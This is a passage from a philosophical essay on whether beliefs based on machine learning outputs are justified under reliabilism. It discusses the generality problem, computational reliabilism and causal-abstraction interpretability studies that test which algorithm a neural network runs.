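A comparison with memory supports Goldberg. If someone reached a belief by bad reasoning years ago and now merely remembers it, a reliabilist will say the belief is still unjustified, even though her memory works perfectly. Her own earlier reasoning counts against the belief, and it is hard to see why another person's earlier reasoning shouldn't count when she relies on that person instead of working the matter out herself.

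Goldberg was writing about people, so extending his view to models is a further step. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, compares model outputs with both testimony and instrument readings, and finds that neither comparison fits perfectly. Like a person, a model can produce a diagnosis after complex and opaque processing, but nobody can hold it to account. Like an instrument, it turns many measurements into one result, but its computations are less well understood than those of most instruments. The lack of accountability shouldn't matter much to a reliabilist. Being able to complain to her neighbour afterwards doesn't make Ann's belief about the bus more likely to be true. The relevant fact is that someone or something else did most of the work of finding the answer, and this is also true of a model. Step 2 is therefore reasonable, though not beyond dispute.

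### Where does the process begin?

If the process can extend beyond the user, someone must say how far back it goes. Brian Weatherson described a "temporal generality problem" in 2012: a belief can be the last stage of several overlapping processes that began at different times and can differ in reliability. The process behind a model's answer might have begun when the user typed her question or when the developers started training the model.

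Suppose a laboratory trains ten models by the same method, and each then does the same number of sums. One model gets 95% right and the other nine each get 40%. The laboratory tests all ten and releases the best. If the process begins with the user's question, it is 95% reliable. If it begins with training, and we count all ten models, it is 45.5% reliable. If it also includes the laboratory's test and its choice of which model to release, the figure rises again, provided the test is good at finding the best model. Including more steps in the process can therefore lower or raise its reliability.

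A reliabilist could say that training only explains why the model is reliable, just as schooling explains why someone is good at arithmetic without being part of each sum she does. This works well for sums but less well when a model repeats a fact from its training text, because that seems closer to remembering, and a remembered belief keeps the faults of its source. Perhaps the process includes training when the model recites a fact but not when it calculates. If so, we would have to know which of the two the model was doing before we could decide whether training was part of the process.

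Buijsman compares Weatherson's problem with what happens when the world changes after training. Models that had accurately predicted how much stock shops would need became highly inaccurate when people began buying far more hand gel and face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. Fraud detectors that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious had similar trouble. But these failures seem to raise a different problem, because the process may begin and end at the same points as before while the cases over which we should measure its reliability have changed.

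### Counting only similar cases

Buijsman argues that neither Comesaña's rule nor Lyons's would give a narrower type, partly because the system "will follow the exact same steps it does for every input". He proposes keeping the broad type and counting only cases similar to the actual one, which would avoid a choice between types.

Buijsman's examples come from tests published in 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how well current models perform. In the experiment with vehicles in unusual poses, the model classified a school bus and a motor scooter correctly with 100% confidence when they were shown from a typical angle. It classified the scooter as a parachute when it was doing a wheelie, and the bus as a snowplough when it was lying on its side. Other models classified a slightly altered picture of a yellow bus as an ostrich, and a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana.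 His argument requires only that a model can be reliable for many ordinary inputs but unreliable over the full range of possible inputs.

Restricting the count to realistic photographs isn't enough either. Buijsman cites a 2018 study of software that classified faces by gender. It was right about 99% of the time for white men, but only 65.3% for the group it classified least accurately. If half the photographs came from each of these groups, it would be right about 82% of the time overall. Buijsman thinks a user could plausibly be justified in believing an output about a white man, so he would count mainly faces that resemble the one in the photograph.

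Buijsman also uses this example to reject the philosopher Peter Graham's suggestion that the range should be normal circumstances, since the faces in both groups are normal. The training data can't define what is normal, because the people who collected it may have left out ordinary cases. The designers' intentions are no better a guide, because a model may turn out to be good at tasks nobody planned for. Buijsman gives the early language model GPT-3 as an example.

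To say which inputs are similar, he suggests using a measure of distance. One that he mentions adds up the differences between two inputs, after dividing each difference by how much that variable typically varies:

distance between x and x′ = sum over all variables k of |x_k − x′_k| ÷ typical spread of k

Suppose two loan applicants differ by £5,000 in income and 20 years in age, and the typical spreads are £10,000 and 10 years. Dividing each difference by its spread and adding the results gives a distance of 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. Someone still has to choose the variables and decide how large a distance is too large.

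How similar two photographs are depends on the variables used to describe them. If the variables are pixels, the altered picture of a bus that the model classified as an ostrich is very close to the original, while a picture of the same bus moved slightly to the left may be much further away. If the variables are the objects in the scene and their positions, the picture with the moved bus is very close to the original. We therefore need a reason to prefer one level of description.

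Buijsman also restricts the range by content. If the output is "hammer", he would count cases where the model outputs "hammer" and cases where it should have. This could mislead someone deciding whether to believe the output. Suppose the model outputs "hammer" 50 times and is right 49 times, but labels 30 other hammers as something else. The model is right in 49 of the 80 cases in Buijsman's range, or 61%, but 98% of its "hammer" outputs are correct. The 30 missed hammers matter to someone who wants to find every hammer, but they are no reason to doubt a "hammer" output.

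Finally, Buijsman requires that the local reliability not be an accident. He discusses Fortuna, who has seen only one barn, a yellow one, and believes that every yellow building is a barn. She happens to live where all the yellow buildings are barns and many of the others are fake barns, so her method works there by luck. Buijsman suggests that training on similar cases makes a model's success more than luck, but he leaves a full account for later work. Training may therefore affect whether an output is justified even if it isn't part of the process.

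The local range replaces the choice between types with a choice between ranges. The case for the local range also weakens if a network runs different algorithms for different inputs, because Lyons's rule could then give narrower types.

### Computational reliabilism

Other philosophers try to establish that a model is reliable without examining how it works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed this approach, called computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. They were responding to Paul Humphreys, who had called a process "epistemically opaque" to someone if she doesn't know all the parts that matter for knowledge. A simulation may involve far more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so if researchers had to check them all, they could never be justified in believing the results.

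Durán and Formanek replace Goldman's belief-forming process with the simulation. On their view, a belief about a simulation's results is justified if it comes from a reliable simulation. They therefore accept step 2, since the model's working is the process that must be reliable, but they deny that anyone needs to follow that working step by step.

They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

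- **Verification and validation:** researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly, and compare its results with measurements.
- **Robustness analysis:** they see whether differently built models give the same result. One comparison that Durán and Formanek describe used two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people and their contacts.
- **A history of successes and failures:** methods that work tend to survive, and programmers learn to avoid those that don't.
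- **Expert knowledge:** this is a fairly weak source by itself, because experts can be idiosyncratic.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek require that these sources also be reliable, and that a researcher who relies on a checking procedure have reasons for thinking it reliable. This fits how scientists behave, but it brings back part of the original difficulty, because each check may need a further check. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain of checks ends.

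Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extended the view to machine learning, arguing that an output is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. Here "algorithm" means the whole program or trained model rather than a step-by-step procedure, its meaning elsewhere. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time. Following Alston, Durán treats this as a tendency, not just a record of past successes. He groups the evidence of reliability, which he calls reliability indicators, into three kinds. The first is technical performance, such as accuracy in tests and the handling of errors. The second is scientific practice, meaning how well the developers have built established concepts, theories and expert knowledge into the model. The third is social and includes debate, replication and clinical trials.

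Durán's main example of a reliable system is BenevolentAI, which identified the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Its developers tested its search methods and gave it a graph of known relations among diseases, genes and drugs. After they announced the result, other scientists warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against other viruses. The debate helped establish when doctors could rely on the recommendation. Durán says that different indicators matter in different contexts and may conflict, and he offers no general way to weigh them.

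### The case against looking inside

Durán contrasts his view with transparency, the view that someone is justified in believing an output when she can see how the model's internal functions led to it. He illustrates the difference with a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They gave it more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of people with no criminal convictions and the rest of people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network had to tell the two groups apart by their faces.

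Wu and Zhang reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.954. This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen photograph from the criminal group than to a randomly chosen one from the other group. Durán mistakenly treats it as a success rate of about 95%. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%. They took this as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting, in which a model fits accidental details of its training data.

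Durán denies that this performance justifies believing that a particular person is a criminal. The network had no connection to any theory of crime, and no scientific debate had supported its results. He adds that transparency wouldn't help, because justifying an output by pointing to the same functions that produced it would be circular.

Seeing how a network reached an answer doesn't by itself show that the answer is right, since someone could follow every step of a bad calculation. But it can provide a reason for distrust. If the network turned out to respond to shirt collars and not to faces, its score would be poor evidence of how well it would do on photographs in which everyone wore the same shirt. Durán allows in a note that a defender of transparency might make a similar reply. A reliabilist could, without circularity, use the internal evidence to identify which type of process was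 at work and then use tests to find out how reliable that type was.

Durán's verdict on the network also leaves unclear what his indicators are for. He defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces mostly true outputs, so if the network did that, the lack of a theory of crime couldn't make it unreliable. If the indicators matter in themselves, he has added a standard other than reliability, which Conee and Feldman's third condition rules out. Durán can avoid this by treating the indicators as evidence about how the network would do elsewhere. He does doubt that its accuracy would hold on a larger and more varied set of photographs, which is a good reason to distrust it and concerns only how often its outputs would be true.

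Alvarado's *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (2024) raises three challenges to the view. One concerns how warrant is transmitted and which properties justify attributing reliability to a system. Another is that an artefact's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. The last concerns opacity about errors. Durán's *Beyond transparency* refers readers to Alvarado's work but doesn't answer it. Durán deliberately leaves open what gives an indicator its power to confer reliability.

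Durán's own examples support the challenge about internal features. He says we trust a microscope partly because its makers used the laws of optics to build it, but that is a fact about how the microscope works inside. BenevolentAI's graph of diseases and drugs is also part of its internal structure. Durán may be right that nobody needs to trace every step to a particular output, but some of his evidence is internal to the model.

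### Which type do the indicators measure?

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán uses "types" and "tokens" to mean kinds of indicator and particular examples of them, not kinds of process. He doesn't mention the generality problem, but it still arises for his view, because each indicator is evidence about some range of uses, and a single output can fall into several of these ranges.

The invented adding model illustrates this. A test on all its questions and a history of its sums are both ordinary technical indicators, but neither is a good guide to a particular short sum. An expert might know enough to ask how often the model gets short sums right, but then she has chosen the type herself, and the theory gives no guidance on how to choose it.

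Durán recognises that a system can be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments with some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors. He calls such systems "locally reliable". This describes the generality problem without solving it, since a reliabilist must still decide whether to assess reliability by country, by hospital or by group of similar patients.

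In a footnote to *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, Durán (2025) expands the process further to include the social, technical and scientific context in which people design, use and maintain the program. This gives one answer to Weatherson, because development becomes part of the process. It also adds to the number of possible types, since an output now comes from a particular laboratory, maintenance team and way of using the program, as well as from the program itself.

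### Errors that are rare but serious

Humphreys objected in 2020 that reliability can't depend only on how often outputs are right. A program used in criminal investigations might almost always identify the right person from a photograph, but then identify someone wildly unsuitable. Humphreys thought one such error could be reason enough for us to withdraw our trust, even if it barely changed the success rate. Durán calls these "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and accepts that they are a challenge for reliabilists.

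In the second paper, he replies by distinguishing random errors from systematic ones. If the error was random, the user had bad luck, and the program may be as reliable as before. To find out, she should run the program at least twice under similar conditions. If the same serious error comes back, it is probably systematic.

Durán's test can show that an error isn't random, but it doesn't show which other inputs are affected. Many programs always give the same output for the same input, so any error not caused by a temporary fault will recur. Mechanism A could get 58 + 67 wrong every time and still be right about every other short sum. The user also needs to try different inputs to find out how far the error extends.

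For systematic errors, Durán asks what was wrong with the indicators:

- An indicator may be inadequate for new conditions. If people start to wear surgical masks, for example, investigators should suspend their trust in a face recogniser until the masks come off or someone improves the program.
- An indicator may be the wrong one, as accuracy was for Wu and Zhang's network, and a better one should then replace it.
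- An indicator may be missing. A system called NarxCare wrongly flagged a patient named Kathryn as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. Durán thinks that doctors and other experts should examine such cases, and that their judgement may override the other indicators.

These are sensible precautions, but most of them are steps to take after an error. Masked faces and pets' prescriptions each define a group of cases in which the program is less reliable than its overall record suggests. Durán's remedy for the masks is, in effect, to stop using the reliability figure for all faces when judging an output about a masked one. This means choosing a narrower type or range, and he gives no general rule for making that choice in advance.

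The failure of the Ariane 5 rocket, another of his examples, shows how much the choice can matter. About 37 seconds after launch, the rocket went off course and destroyed itself. Its guidance software had tried to convert a number based on the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, but the number was above 32,767, the format's maximum. Engineers had reused this part of the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked. Its record was excellent for "converting velocity values", but all the successes belonged to the narrower type "converting values that fit the format", so the record was no evidence that it could convert a larger value.

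This suggests that Humphreys's objection is better understood as a point about what an error can show about the model. The harm an error does is a reason to demand a higher success rate before acting, but it doesn't change how often the outputs are true. A bizarre error can also be evidence that the model wasn't doing what we thought. If a program takes a bus for an ostrich, we have reason to doubt that it recognises buses by the features we would use, and so that its successes belong to the type we had in mind. One such error could reasonably lower our trust in many other outputs, even though it hardly changes the overall success rate. Durán replies that demanding no serious errors would ask more than any epistemology can provide. That is fair, but someone can accept it and still think the error shows the need for a different type.

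### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Vandenburgh thinks that reliability isn't enough for trust, even when the errors are neither serious nor strange. He describes a hospital that trains a model to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. The images of infected and uninfected patients come from different collections, and the model learns to use differences between the collections that are unrelated to the disease, such as the amount of space above a patient's shoulders. It does extremely well in tests and may do reasonably well in practice, but relying on it seems inappropriate.

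On his view, we should trust a model only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. Knowledge takes more than a justified true belief. In a well-known example, someone looks at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14. Her belief is true and justified, but she doesn't know the time. Many philosophers explain this by saying that knowledge must be safe, meaning that the belief couldn't easily have been false. Her belief isn't safe, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a few minutes later.

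Vandenburgh also points out that a model can achieve a high success rate almost automatically. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that never reports it will be right 98% of the time. A reliabilist could object that the model is right about 0% of sick patients, but the type "patients who are sick" already includes the answer the doctor wants. All of the model's outputs are "no disease", 98% of them are true, and the doctor may be unable to identify a narrower type without another test. The safety condition gives a different result if a patient could easily have been ill. The belief that he is healthy could then easily have been false, because the model would have given the same answer.

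Vandenburgh requires knowledge because he thinks we should believe or act on something only if we know it. He supports this with a court case in which the only evidence against a bus company is that it runs 80% of the buses in town. Most people would not hold the company liable on that basis, but they accept statistical evidence for other purposes. If 98% of patients are healthy, a hospital may reasonably use that figure to decide how many beds it needs. Knowledge seems a better requirement for blaming someone or ending the search for a diagnosis than for every use of a model.

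The safety condition still requires a choice like the reliabilist's, because someone must decide which alternatives count as close. The X-ray model's answer may be safe if we vary only the patient's lungs, but unsafe if we also vary the patient's posture. Vandenburgh's condition still shows why internal evidence might matter before any error has occurred. If we learned that a model used the space above the shoulders, we could predict that its answers would change with posture. Vandenburgh cautions that it is usually unclear how much the features highlighted by interpretation methods contribute to a model's decision.

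### Assessing the workflow instead of the model

*From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf 2026) extends computational reliabilism from the model alone to the workflow in which scientists use it. Rathkopf argues that generative models, which produce complex new outputs such as protein structures or weather maps, will always generate some false outputs, known as hallucinations. The models are also too opaque for researchers to trace each hallucination to a fault they could fix. Scientists can still draw reliable conclusions because the larger workflow filters the model's outputs or warns about them.

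AlphaFold 3, for instance, predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules. Some regions of proteins have no stable shape, but the model sometimes predicts a compact one. The system therefore generates many candidate structures and ranks them with a separately trained error predictor and rules from chemistry, such as a penalty when too many atoms overlap. It also gives a confidence score for each part of the chosen structure. Its developers tested these scores on proteins outside the training data and found that low scores tend to mark regions without a stable shape.

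These scores help with the choice of type. A biologist looking at one part of a structure can ask how accurate the system is on parts with similar scores. She can see the score before she knows whether the prediction is right, so she isn't choosing the type to fit the outcome. The scores come from the system itself, and she can use them to sort its outputs without following the network's internal steps. But the score doesn't determine every choice of type. If scores of 90 were accurate for human proteins and misleading for viral ones, she would have to decide whether to group the two together.

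Rathkopf's other example is SEEDS, a system that generates many weather forecasts from a few conventional ones. A typical set contains 512 forecasts, and the system's developers can't rule out that some describe physically impossible weather. But a meteorologist doesn't rely on any single forecast. If 20 of the 512 were impossible, they could change the share that predict rain by at most about four percentage points. An estimate from the whole set may therefore deserve considerable trust even if a single forecast deserves little, provided the errors are few and don't all skew the estimate in the same direction. The developers also corrected the results for bias and tested the probabilities against held-back data.

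Rathkopf argues that past success supports future trust only if future conditions are relevantly similar, and that people need background knowledge to judge which similarities matter, so a good track record is not enough by itself. Chemists and meteorologists already have much of that knowledge for protein structures and weather. He concludes that such workflows are possible only where the science of the subject is sufficiently mature. People will often use a general-purpose chatbot on subjects where nobody has built comparable checks, and they will still have to decide which of its past answers are a good guide to the present one.

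## Testing which algorithm a network runs: causal abstraction, 2021 to 2026

To apply Lyons's rule, we need to know which algorithm a network ran, and correct answers alone can't establish that. Since the early 2020s, researchers have tested proposed algorithms by changing a network's internal state and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the predictions hold for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

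### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and someone proposes that it first works out a + b and then adds c. The network could give all the right answers without ever computing that partial sum. The test goes as follows:

1. Match the partial sum to some part of the network, such as a group of artificial neurons in the fifth layer.
2. Give the network 4, 5, 6 and record the activity of that part. If the proposal is right, this activity stands for 9.
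3. Give the network 1, 2, 3, but replace the activity of the same part with the recorded activity and let the rest of the network run as usual.
4. Compare the output with the algorithm's prediction. The algorithm adds 9 to 3, so it predicts 12. Without the swap, the answer would be 6.

Researchers call this an interchange intervention. The Eiffel Tower experiment used the same kind of swap, but here the algorithm predicts the exact output.

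One successful swap is weak evidence about which algorithm a network runs. The table shows what a network that adds correctly would output for the input 1, 2, 3 after a swap, depending on what the copied activity represents.

| The copied activity stands for | Copied from 4, 5, 6 | Copied from 2, 4, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the sum | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 7 |
| b | 9 | 8 |
| c | 9 | 10 |
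| a + b | 12 | 9 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 12 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 13 |

If copying from 4, 5, 6 gives an output of 12, the copied part could hold any of three partial sums, because each of those numbers is 3 more than its counterpart in 1, 2, 3. Copying from 2, 4, 7 gives a different output in every row. Even then, a part that holds a and b without having added them would produce the same outputs as a part that holds their sum. To distinguish the two, one can try to swap a alone at the same point in the network. If that works, the network hasn't yet added a to another number.

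Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the general requirement. For every intervention i in a chosen set:

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i)

Here τ translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

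In the simplest case, each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues build a small network by hand in which one neuron computes max(0, x − y) and another max(0, y − x). The two neurons are equally active only when x = y, so together they represent whether the inputs are the same. Trained networks, however, usually spread one piece of information over many neurons. For instance, a partial sum may correspond to the combined activity of two neurons, so that neither holds it alone. Researchers therefore often rotate the axes along which they measure activity before they look for a match. A method called distributed alignment search learns the rotation by trial and error from many swaps.

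Geiger and colleagues report that this step mattered for a network that takes two pairs of objects and determines whether both pairs match or neither does. An earlier study found no groups of neurons that stood for "the first pair match" and "the second pair match", but it found both values after a rotation.

### Scoring the swaps

Few algorithms fit a trained network perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy:

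interchange intervention accuracy = swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts ÷ all swaps tried

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), an early study, used a stricter standard. It considered only inputs that the network had answered correctly, and looked for the largest set of them in which swaps between any two inputs succeeded in both directions. This is a sensible way to study how a network gets things right, but a reliabilist couldn't use such a set as a process type, because its reliability would be 100% however many mistakes the network made on other inputs.

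### Four ways to check a price

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, applied the method to Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model with seven billion weights. They told it to say yes if an item's cost was between two given amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and no otherwise. It answered correctly 85% of the time. They kept the difference between the two amounts within $2.50 to $7.50 because the model made too many errors when the difference was smaller or larger.

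They tested four algorithms, all of which would always give the right answer:

| Algorithm | Intermediate value tested | Best score | Score with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the lower limit, then do the rest in one step | Whether the price is above the lower limit | 90% | about 50% |
| Check each limit separately | Whether the price is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 86% | about 50% |
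| Measure the distance from the midpoint | The midpoint of the two limits | 70% | about 60% |
| Treat the limits as one interval | The interval | 72% | about 60% |

Suppose the model has to say whether $5 lies between $3 and $8, and we swap in part of its activity from a run in which it had to say whether $2 lies between $4 and $9. If that part represents whether the price is above the lower limit, its value changes from "yes" to "no", and the answer should change to "no" as well. If it represents the midpoint of the two limits, its value changes from $5.50 to $6.50, but the answer should remain "yes" because $5 is still within $2.50 of the midpoint.

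The results favour the first two algorithms. Their scores slightly exceed the model's own accuracy because a swap sometimes puts the model in a better state than before. The two algorithms are compatible, since the second only adds detail to the step that the first leaves undivided.

The rotation has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, so it could have fitted accidental patterns. To check, Wu and colleagues learned a rotation for the lower-limit algorithm with limits of $5.49 and $8.49, then tested it with limits of $2.51 and $5.51. The score was 94% with the first pair and 95% with the second. For the algorithm that checks both limits, the score was 83% when they put irrelevant text before the question, and the same when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". They also tried the method on a model of the same design with random weights, which couldn't do the task at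 all. Its score reached 69%, about the same as always predicting the most common answer, but fell to 0% in all of these checks.

On 1,000 questions the model had answered wrongly, the algorithm that checks both limits still scored up to 71%, with high scores in much the same places in the network as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism for these questions and narrowly misses the right output. If so, Lyons's rule could put the wrong answers in the same type as the right ones, as a rule must to avoid the single-case problem. The evidence is modest, since a score of 71% leaves room for other mechanisms.

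### Different steps for different inputs

Buijsman's argument for keeping a broad type assumes that an AI system takes the same steps for every input. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, give some reason to doubt this. They trained GPT-2 small, an old 12-layer language model, to add three whole numbers from 1 to 10 until it got all 1,000 possible sums right. Then they looked in each layer for the separate numbers, the partial sums and the total.

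Up to the fourth layer, they could swap each number separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could swap only the total. In the layers between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than the other partial sums, probably because the model reads left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second. But it fitted only some of the swaps. The total scored 100% at every layer, even where the numbers were still separate, because a part of the network that carries all three numbers also determines their total. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model because it gives no information about the steps in between.

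They point out that a score of, say, 70% is hard to interpret, because the algorithm could be mostly right or a completely misleading account of the network. They therefore divide the inputs into groups and match each group to a different algorithm. For example, a combined account might propose that the network adds the first two numbers first when a is at most 3, the last two first when a is from 4 to 6, and all three at once when a is larger. They measure an account's strength by the share of inputs it assigns to something other than the trivial model.

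Combinations of algorithms covered more inputs than single algorithms when the required score was high. In a second task, the same kind of model worked out the truth value of 64 short logical formulas, such as "not (not X and Y)". In one comparison that required a perfect score, no single algorithm covered more than half of the formulas, but a combination covered 75%.

Some improvement was to be expected because the procedure assigns each input to whichever algorithm its swaps fit. Many of the combinations also describe different stages of one calculation. At layer 7, the network may have already added the first two numbers for some inputs but not for others. This is a weaker result than finding that the network uses entirely different algorithms, but it shows that experiments can test whether a network follows the same algorithm every time.

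Using these groups as process types would be risky. GPT-2 got every sum right, so every group was 100% reliable and the grouping couldn't affect any verdict. But in a network that makes mistakes, wrong answers will often lead to failed swaps, because the proposed algorithms always give the right answer. The procedure would then tend to leave mistakes out of the groups it explains, making those groups look more reliable than they are. A reliabilist would need to define each group by something that doesn't depend on whether the swaps succeed, such as the size of *a*, and then count all the answers in it, right or wrong.

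### Many explanations that pass

Wu and colleagues conceded that an algorithm with a perfect score might not be the only correct one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined how often more than one explanation passes. They trained networks so small that they could list every possible circuit. One network had two layers of three neurons between its inputs and its output and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

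The researchers first looked for circuits that still gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 and could interpret each as a set of logical steps in about 536 ways on average, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. Then they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each might be running. Both achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network.

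The problem got worse in larger networks. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the network. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations but didn't eliminate the problem. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

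These networks were tiny by current standards, and "exclusive or" has only four possible inputs, apart from some random noise, so the tests had few chances to tell two algorithms apart. The totals also count one algorithm found in two places as two conflicting explanations. Someone who classifies processes by algorithm can ignore many of those conflicts, but she still has to account for two different algorithms both passing with perfect scores.

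This may not trouble a reliabilist, though. If two algorithms both fit every run of a network, the types they define contain the same runs, so the types are equally reliable within that network. Olsson allows a rule to pick out several types as long as they agree, so the reliabilist needn't choose between them. But Lyons's types also depend on parameters, which can differ between algorithms. If repeated addition and partial products both fitted a network, his rule would sort the same answers in two ways, and an answer could belong to two types with different success rates.

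Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that an explanation needn't be unique as long as it helps people predict or control the network. They doubt that simplicity is enough to choose a single explanation for those who want one, since it would be strange to reject an entirely different explanation only because it involved one more neuron. They think it may be better to require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or to pass several kinds of test.

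### Any algorithm, if the mapping is free enough

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, went further. Most studies allow only linear mappings between the network and the algorithm, of which rotations are one kind, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any such restriction, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

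- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for written text.
- Different inputs always produce different states in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, there is some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

An imaginary codebook for the network that adds three numbers can roughly explain why this works. Each input produces its own state, so the codebook can list the value of a + b next to every state, whether or not the network has computed it. When a swap calls for a partial sum of 9 and a third number of 3, the codebook always has a state that makes the network output 12. Every swap therefore succeeds, but only because the person who wrote the codebook added the numbers.

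The theorem shows only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn mappings from data. In one task, a language model had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order of the names and then chooses one. With flexible, non-linear mappings, the algorithm scored 100% even on untrained models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because these models couldn't perform the task.

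The largest model tested, which had 410 million weights, began to show the ability to complete the sentences after about 3,000 training steps. But the most flexible mapping gave nearly perfect scores before training began and throughout it. A high score from such a mapping is therefore not evidence that the network runs the algorithm, or even that it can do the task.

### Restricting the mapping

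The obvious remedy is to allow only linear mappings. In the sentence task, their scores rose roughly in step with the model's ability and came close to perfect only once it had finished training. But a reliabilist needs a reason for the restriction other than liking its results, just as Goldman needed a reason for admitting only psychological kinds.

There is a fairly good reason to allow only linear mappings. Each layer of a typical network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so later layers can easily use information that a linear mapping can find. Geiger and colleagues mention that neuroscientists give a similar reason for using linear mappings to study the brain. The restriction is also less arbitrary than it might look, because it is based on how the network works rather than on which algorithm we hope to find.

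The restriction to linear mappings may still exclude too much. Other researchers found that small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols stored each symbol's position in the size of the activity instead of its direction, which no linear mapping can capture. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large language model that stored an algorithm's variable non-linearly, but they cite work from 2026 on more complex arrangements and expect that researchers will have to deal with them. The restriction may also be too loose. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear mappings sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the mapping may have been doing part of the task. They lean towards linear mappings in this case but admit they can't formally justify that preference.

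Another remedy is to require the mapping to work on cases that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested a flexible mapping on sentences with new names, it failed, which suggests that it had memorised the old names. The model with random weights in the Alpaca study failed similarly, while Alpaca passed. This requirement doesn't rule out non-linear mappings in advance, and it tests for the fault that makes the codebook worthless.

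### When is it true that a network runs an algorithm?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, think there is one ideal explanation of how a model behaves on a given range of inputs. They consider an explanation faithful to the extent that its steps closely match the activity in each layer of the model. This would give Lyons the fact he needs. But an algorithm such as "add a and b, then add c" doesn't predict any particular pattern of activity until someone maps its steps onto the model, so researchers still have to decide which mappings to allow. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one correct division, and would judge each division by how well it helps researchers understand, predict and control the model.

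Geiger and colleagues separate two questions that these views treat as one: whether a network implements an algorithm, and whether saying so is a good explanation. They hold that a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under some mapping, and they place no restriction on the mapping. They therefore accept that such claims are easily true, as Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies, but they deny that every true claim is a good explanation.

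Their example is a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. It computes the answer from all four objects in a single step and separately records whether the first pair match, but never uses this record. The answer and the record together always determine whether the second pair match, so under a suitable mapping the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. Most people would say it doesn't really do this. Changing the record has no effect on the answer, so to change the result of the first comparison, we would have to rewire the step that computes the answer.

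Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about explanation. They argue that if we cared only about a fixed set of inputs to one system, nothing would be better than an algorithm that correctly predicts the effect of every intervention. Usually we also want to know what the system will do with new inputs. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by a general method, we can expect her to succeed with arrows as well, provided she can tell up from down. An algorithm supports this kind of prediction only if the system can run new inputs through the same steps, which is unlikely if the mapping has little to do with how the system works.

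Geiger and colleagues suggest in passing that the difficulty of learning the flexible mappings supports their view, but only some of Sutter and colleagues' results show that difficulty. Even non-linear mappings scored about 50% for an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Non-linear mappings did very well for the two algorithms that compare pairs and for the sentence task. A mapping's failure to transfer to new names is better evidence that it is artificial than the difficulty of learning it.

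Their account also helps classify mistakes. Suppose a network follows an algorithm on every input except 58 + 67. Strictly, it implements a slightly different algorithm with that exception built in, but treating the exception as a separate process would bring back the single-case problem. Geiger and colleagues allow that the simpler algorithm may explain more even though it fits less well, because it may better predict new cases. A reliabilist therefore has a reason to put the mistake in the same type as the correct sums, unless further tests show that the network handles 58 + 67 differently.

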